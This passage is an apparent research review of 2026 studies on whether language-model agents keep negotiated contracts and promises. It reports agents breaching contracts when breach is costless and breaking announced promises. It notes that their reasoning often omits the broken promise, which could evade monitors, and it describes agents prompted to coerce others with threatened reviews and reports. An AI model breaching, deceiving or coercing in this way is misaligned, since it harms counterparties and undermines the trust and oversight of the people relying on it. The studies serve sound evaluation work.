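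This result also concerns a single forced deviation, so it does not contradict the pricing audit. An agent that could plan several trades ahead might still find a profitable breach. The patient deviator in Diplomacy exploited the same kind of weakness, because its opponents could punish frequent breaches but not one that came late enough in the game.

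## Do language-model agents keep the agreements they negotiate?

Agents built on language models, the software behind chatbots, can negotiate a contract in ordinary words and then carry it out. In a simulated supply contract, they often keep their word until their partner can no longer punish a breach, like the patient deviator in Diplomacy, although nobody trained them for that simulation.

### A supply contract that nobody enforces

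Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, describe a test called ContractSim. In its main version, one agent orders pizza, pasta and soup from another, which has to buy the ingredients. They negotiate for up to 50 rounds and have a deal if the customer accepts the supplier's latest formal contract. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks and the supplier delivers in even ones. No court enforces the contract, and the agents cannot communicate or renegotiate after signing. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the prompts told each agent to maximise its own payoff.

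The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. To judge the contracts, Sajja and colleagues calculated the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-efficient contracts the parties could find if they shared their private information. When costs and deliveries were predictable, the agents' contracts came close to this frontier, and some were on it.

The agents did worse under uncertainty. In the hardest environment, mozzarella was equally likely to cost $1 or $3, the supplier might receive as little as half of an order it had paid for in full, and up to two units of each ingredient could spoil between orders. Only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts there that left both sides better off than no deal. Seven did so in an equally uncertain environment where the customer valued the food more and the supplier started with more money, and all nine did in the other four environments.

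Hidden information is only part of the explanation, because a simple bargaining rule did better without seeing the other side's information. Under this rule, each party starts with a high target, lowers it towards its disagreement payoff as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets the current target. For example, suppose a party starts with a target of $80, would get $20 without a deal, and lowers its target at a steady rate. Halfway through, it accepts any offer of at least $50.

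The agents also left their contracts incomplete. No contract included a term for shortages, such as a smaller payment after a missed delivery. Only 77.4% of the contracts gave the parties at least a 95% chance of being able to keep all their promises. When prompted to plan for such events, the agents added more terms, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

### Skipping the last payment

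Sajja and colleagues measured breach by giving each model 180 prepared contracts instead of the ones it had negotiated. The table shows results with a scripted partner that kept the contract until the model broke it, at which point the partner stopped trading. The customer's payoff is the money it has left plus the value of the food it received.

| Agent | Payoff as customer | Customer turns that complied | Profit as supplier | Games in which the supplier breached first |
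|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $347.10 | 94.4% | $53.90 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $355.80 | 91.9% | $40.70 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $366.10 | 83.1% | $54.70 | 28.9% |
| Scripted agent that tries to comply | $343.80 | 100% | $49.00 | 2.8% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol breached in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment. That payment is due in week 11, after the last delivery in week 10, so a customer loses nothing by skipping it, whereas skipping an earlier payment loses the deliveries that would have followed. GPT-5.6 Sol complied on almost exactly 83.3% of its turns, the rate for a customer that skips one of its six payments in every game.

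The breach cost at that point is zero, so a party that cares only about its own payoff should breach. Making the last payment earlier would not solve the problem, because a supplier that already had all its money would have no reason to make the last delivery.

Suppliers sometimes breached for a similar reason. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped because it judged that it would lose less by giving up the payments than by delivering. But in a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classified only 55.6% of supplier breaches as deliberate, compared with 93.6% of customer breaches. Gemini earned less as a supplier than the scripted agent, so its breaches did not make it better off overall.

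In the uncertain environments, the models breached about as often when the parties had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil the contract as when they had a 55% chance, so the difficulty of fulfilling contracts does not explain the breaches either.

When a partner cheated from the start, the models protected themselves by also breaching the agreement in 89.5% to 100% of the games where this was possible, but some were slow to do so. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 to a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

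Sajja and colleagues then added instructions not to breach first, or told the agents to expect repeated dealings. These prompts reduced breach to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. But with both additions, customers' payoffs fell towards the scripted agent's, and suppliers earned substantially less than it did. A business that deploys such an agent therefore has a financial reason to leave the instructions out. The models also breached often when the test was about hotel cleaning or computer hosting instead of catering.

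### Promises that the models did not choose

An agent that breaks a contract in ContractSim saves money at its partner's expense, but breaking a promise can also help everyone. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using six one-round games and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model saw the rules and all the players' public announcements, including its own, and then made its actual choice. The prompt told it to maximise its own outcome, and there was no penalty for breaking a promise.

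In one game, three players share a lake, and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their promise, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches only one, it breaks its promise, but the lake survives and it gets one fish instead of none.

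For the possible combinations of announcements, Shi and colleagues checked what each choice would do if the other players kept their word. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The next table shows how often they broke a promise in each way when the game allowed it.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it |
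|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model but harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The first category is broader than it sounds because harm to the group in the fishing game means only that the lake collapses. A model that promised to catch nothing and then took five fish from a safe lake would therefore count as harmless.

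The average of 56.6% is also hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues assigned the promises. If every announcement were equally likely, an agent that ignored its own announcements would break them half the time in games with two options and five times in six in games with six. Three of the games had two options and three had six, so its average would be 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. Most of the other models had lower rates, which suggests that the announcements had some influence but did not bind the models firmly. Models might treat promises differently if they had chosen them or if another party had given something in return.

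Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to check whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the broken promises. In about half of 20,428 cases, the reasoning did not mention the announcement. In about 16%, it described the choice in terms such as lying or betrayal, or discussed strategic points such as whether others would also break their word. The share with no mention ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Someone who monitors an agent by searching its reasoning for signs of deceit could therefore miss many broken promises. The models may still have considered their promises, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning that outsiders can see.

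### Letting a program enforce the contract

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested breakable and enforced agreements. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip adds 5.

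Wyse and colleagues paired each of six models with a copy of itself on 80 boards of a game in which players can agree to pay for some of each other's later moves, but either may refuse when the time comes. Each player's goal was to maximise its own score. Averaged across the models, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments, sometimes because they had run out of chips.

| Model | Promised payments not made | Joint score as a share of the maximum |
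|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 66% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 52% |

Keeping promises did not guarantee a high joint score, because players also have to find a good route and agree on enough payments to complete it. Haiku almost always paid but scored slightly lower than Maverick. GPT-4.1 also scored lower than Scout, although it paid more reliably.

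Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate an enforceable contract before moving. In one version, a language model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments, which both players had to approve. The program made each payment automatically, and a player with too few chips to pay lost its whole score. This raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Whether a contract helped depended on its form. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with the coded contract. When the contract was in ordinary language and a judge model decided at each move whether it applied, both reached the goal in only 46% of games.

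The players promised about the same number of payments in both kinds of contract, an average of 1.3 each, so they usually needed further trades to finish. Players with ordinary-language contracts agreed on only half as many of these trades as players with coded contracts. When they refused to trade, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning in 94% of cases, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts. They may have relied too heavily on a contract that did not cover everything they needed.

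On boards where only the red player could finish alone, the coded contract raised the blue player's average score by 68%. The red player's score did not change significantly, although its stronger position should have let it ask for something in return. The experiment used older and smaller models than ContractSim did, and most of them played each board only once under each type of contract.

### Preventing breach or punishing it

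An enforced contract is one of several mechanisms for making agreements reliable. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four of them in *CoopEval*, using the same six models. Their games included a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In a single round without any of these mechanisms, recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

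With repetition, the same players meet again without knowing which round will be the last, so each can punish the other's defection later. With reputation, players change partners but can see how a new partner has behaved before.

The other two methods change the game. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. With mediation, they can let a third party choose for them according to a published rule. For example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and acting alone earns at most 1. If the other player acts alone, the mediator defects, which is the best response.

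Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four methods can work in theory. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each method allows a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs.

In practice, the methods differed greatly. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff from general defection and 1 is the payoff from cooperation:

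| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, including the history of a partner's past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, showing only a partner's own recent games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

The two most successful methods, delegation and contracts, do not depend on players punishing each other. A player that has delegated cannot change its mind, and one that has signed a contract cannot avoid the payment. Repetition and reputation still let players defect, so they depend on other players to respond.

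The models did worse with the longer history, although in theory it should help because it can show whether a player defected to punish a cheat or was itself cheating. Tewolde suggests that a contract's explicit payments are easier for the models to interpret than a partner's history. But Tewolde and colleagues tested only one or two of the many possible designs for each method. Their reputation systems, for instance, gave players no way to agree on which past actions deserved punishment.

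Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users increasingly chose the models that earned the most. The average score fell to 0.021 without any support, but rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Competition among self-interested agents can therefore favour cooperation or defection, depending on the rules they interact under.

### Using trust in repeated negotiations

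Players can benefit from a reputation system only if they act on what they learn. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where five parties negotiated 20 different projects, one after another. Each project had five issues with four options each, and each party had a private minimum score below which it preferred no deal. A proposal needed the support of four parties, including the proposer, within 15 rounds. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail.

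A project always had at least one deal that met the minimums of all four honest parties. A proposal could lose only one vote and still pass, so if the saboteur voted against it, all four honest parties had to agree. Any one of them could then block a deal by holding out for better terms.

After each negotiation, the agents gave each other trust scores, which were the only information they carried into the next one. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of calculating these scores and focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But the scores alone did not significantly increase agreement for either model.

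Trust scores helped when the prompt also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. In a group with one tough bargainer and three more flexible agents, Grok reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations without the scores. With scores and guidance, the figure rose to 68.5% under two of the three scoring methods. Gemini gained less, at most 16 percentage points.

To test whether the guidance had simply produced better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the scores it had formed without guidance and added only the instructions for using them. In the same group, adding these instructions raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the scores alone. Guidance with random scores, or with the same score for everyone, did not significantly increase agreement compared with no scores.

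Grok had enough information to recognise the saboteur but did not make full use of it. Some honest agents rejected an acceptable deal because they assumed the saboteur's opposition had already doomed it. This experiment did not test whether anyone kept a signed agreement, but if agents do not act on a bad reputation, the risk of earning one will do little to deter breach.

### What happens when agents make threats

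Quietly skipping a last payment to keep the money is different from threatening breach to get better terms. A party that makes such a threat does best if it never has to carry it out. ContractSim prevents communication after signing, so agents cannot make these threats, and its breach rates do not show how often they would. The language-model buyers in the hold-up experiment came closer to threatening breach because they would let an option lapse to get a lower price, but they could not send messages.

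CT-Bench provides some evidence on threats made before an agreement. In one type of contract, the players negotiated payments in points for reaching the goal. When the red player could finish alone and made take-it-or-leave-it demands, it secured an average of 7.4 points more than it gave. Its threat to walk away was credible because it did not need a deal. Deadline pressure was usually associated with a net loss when the red player could finish alone. When both players needed help, it was associated with a gain of only 1.3 points. These are correlations, so the demands may not have caused the better terms.

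Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested explicit threats between two agents negotiating a meeting time, each on behalf of a team leader. Each leader preferred an hour when the other already had a commitment, but one hour was acceptable to both. In ordinary negotiations, the agents always reached an agreement, and it was almost always a compromise.

In the coercion test, one agent was prompted to insist on its preferred hour and pressure the other. It could not compromise or argue about the merits of the times. It could file a permanent negative review of the other agent's team leader, or report the other agent for misconduct, which might lead to that agent's suspension. The other agent received a notice of each review or report.

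| | Ordinary negotiation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| First agent gets its preferred hour | 2.7% | 53.5% |
| No meeting | 0% | 44.7% |
| First agent's average score | 0.511 | 0.544 |

An agent scores 1 for its preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly hour or no meeting. Coercion often won the first agent its preferred hour, but failed negotiations offset most of the gain. If the second agent is scored the same way, their combined score is 1 whether they compromise or the first agent gets its preferred hour. Coercion then reduces their average combined score from about 1 to about 0.55, entirely because some meetings never take place.

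The measured failure rate is probably too high, because Smith and colleagues mistakenly stopped the coercion negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12. Every negotiation that failed had reached this limit, and some of these pairs might have agreed with more time.

The result also depended on which model received the threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the preferred hour in only 13% of negotiations, and 83% ended without a meeting. Gemma 4 31B gave it up in 79% and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rarely made threats themselves, doing so in only 21 of the 4,461 runs across the whole study where the prompt called for coercion. All 21 were in the scheduling task.

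This experiment combines a threat to harm the other side with a refusal to concede, which bargaining theory treats separately. In another version, the first agent had no way to punish the other but was still prompted to hold out for its preferred hour and rely on persuasion. It won that hour in 36.3% of negotiations, and 34.9% failed even with the full 12 messages. Much of the deadlock under coercion may therefore come from the instruction not to give way. The threats also concerned harm outside the deal, so the results are only indirect evidence about threats to breach a signed contract.
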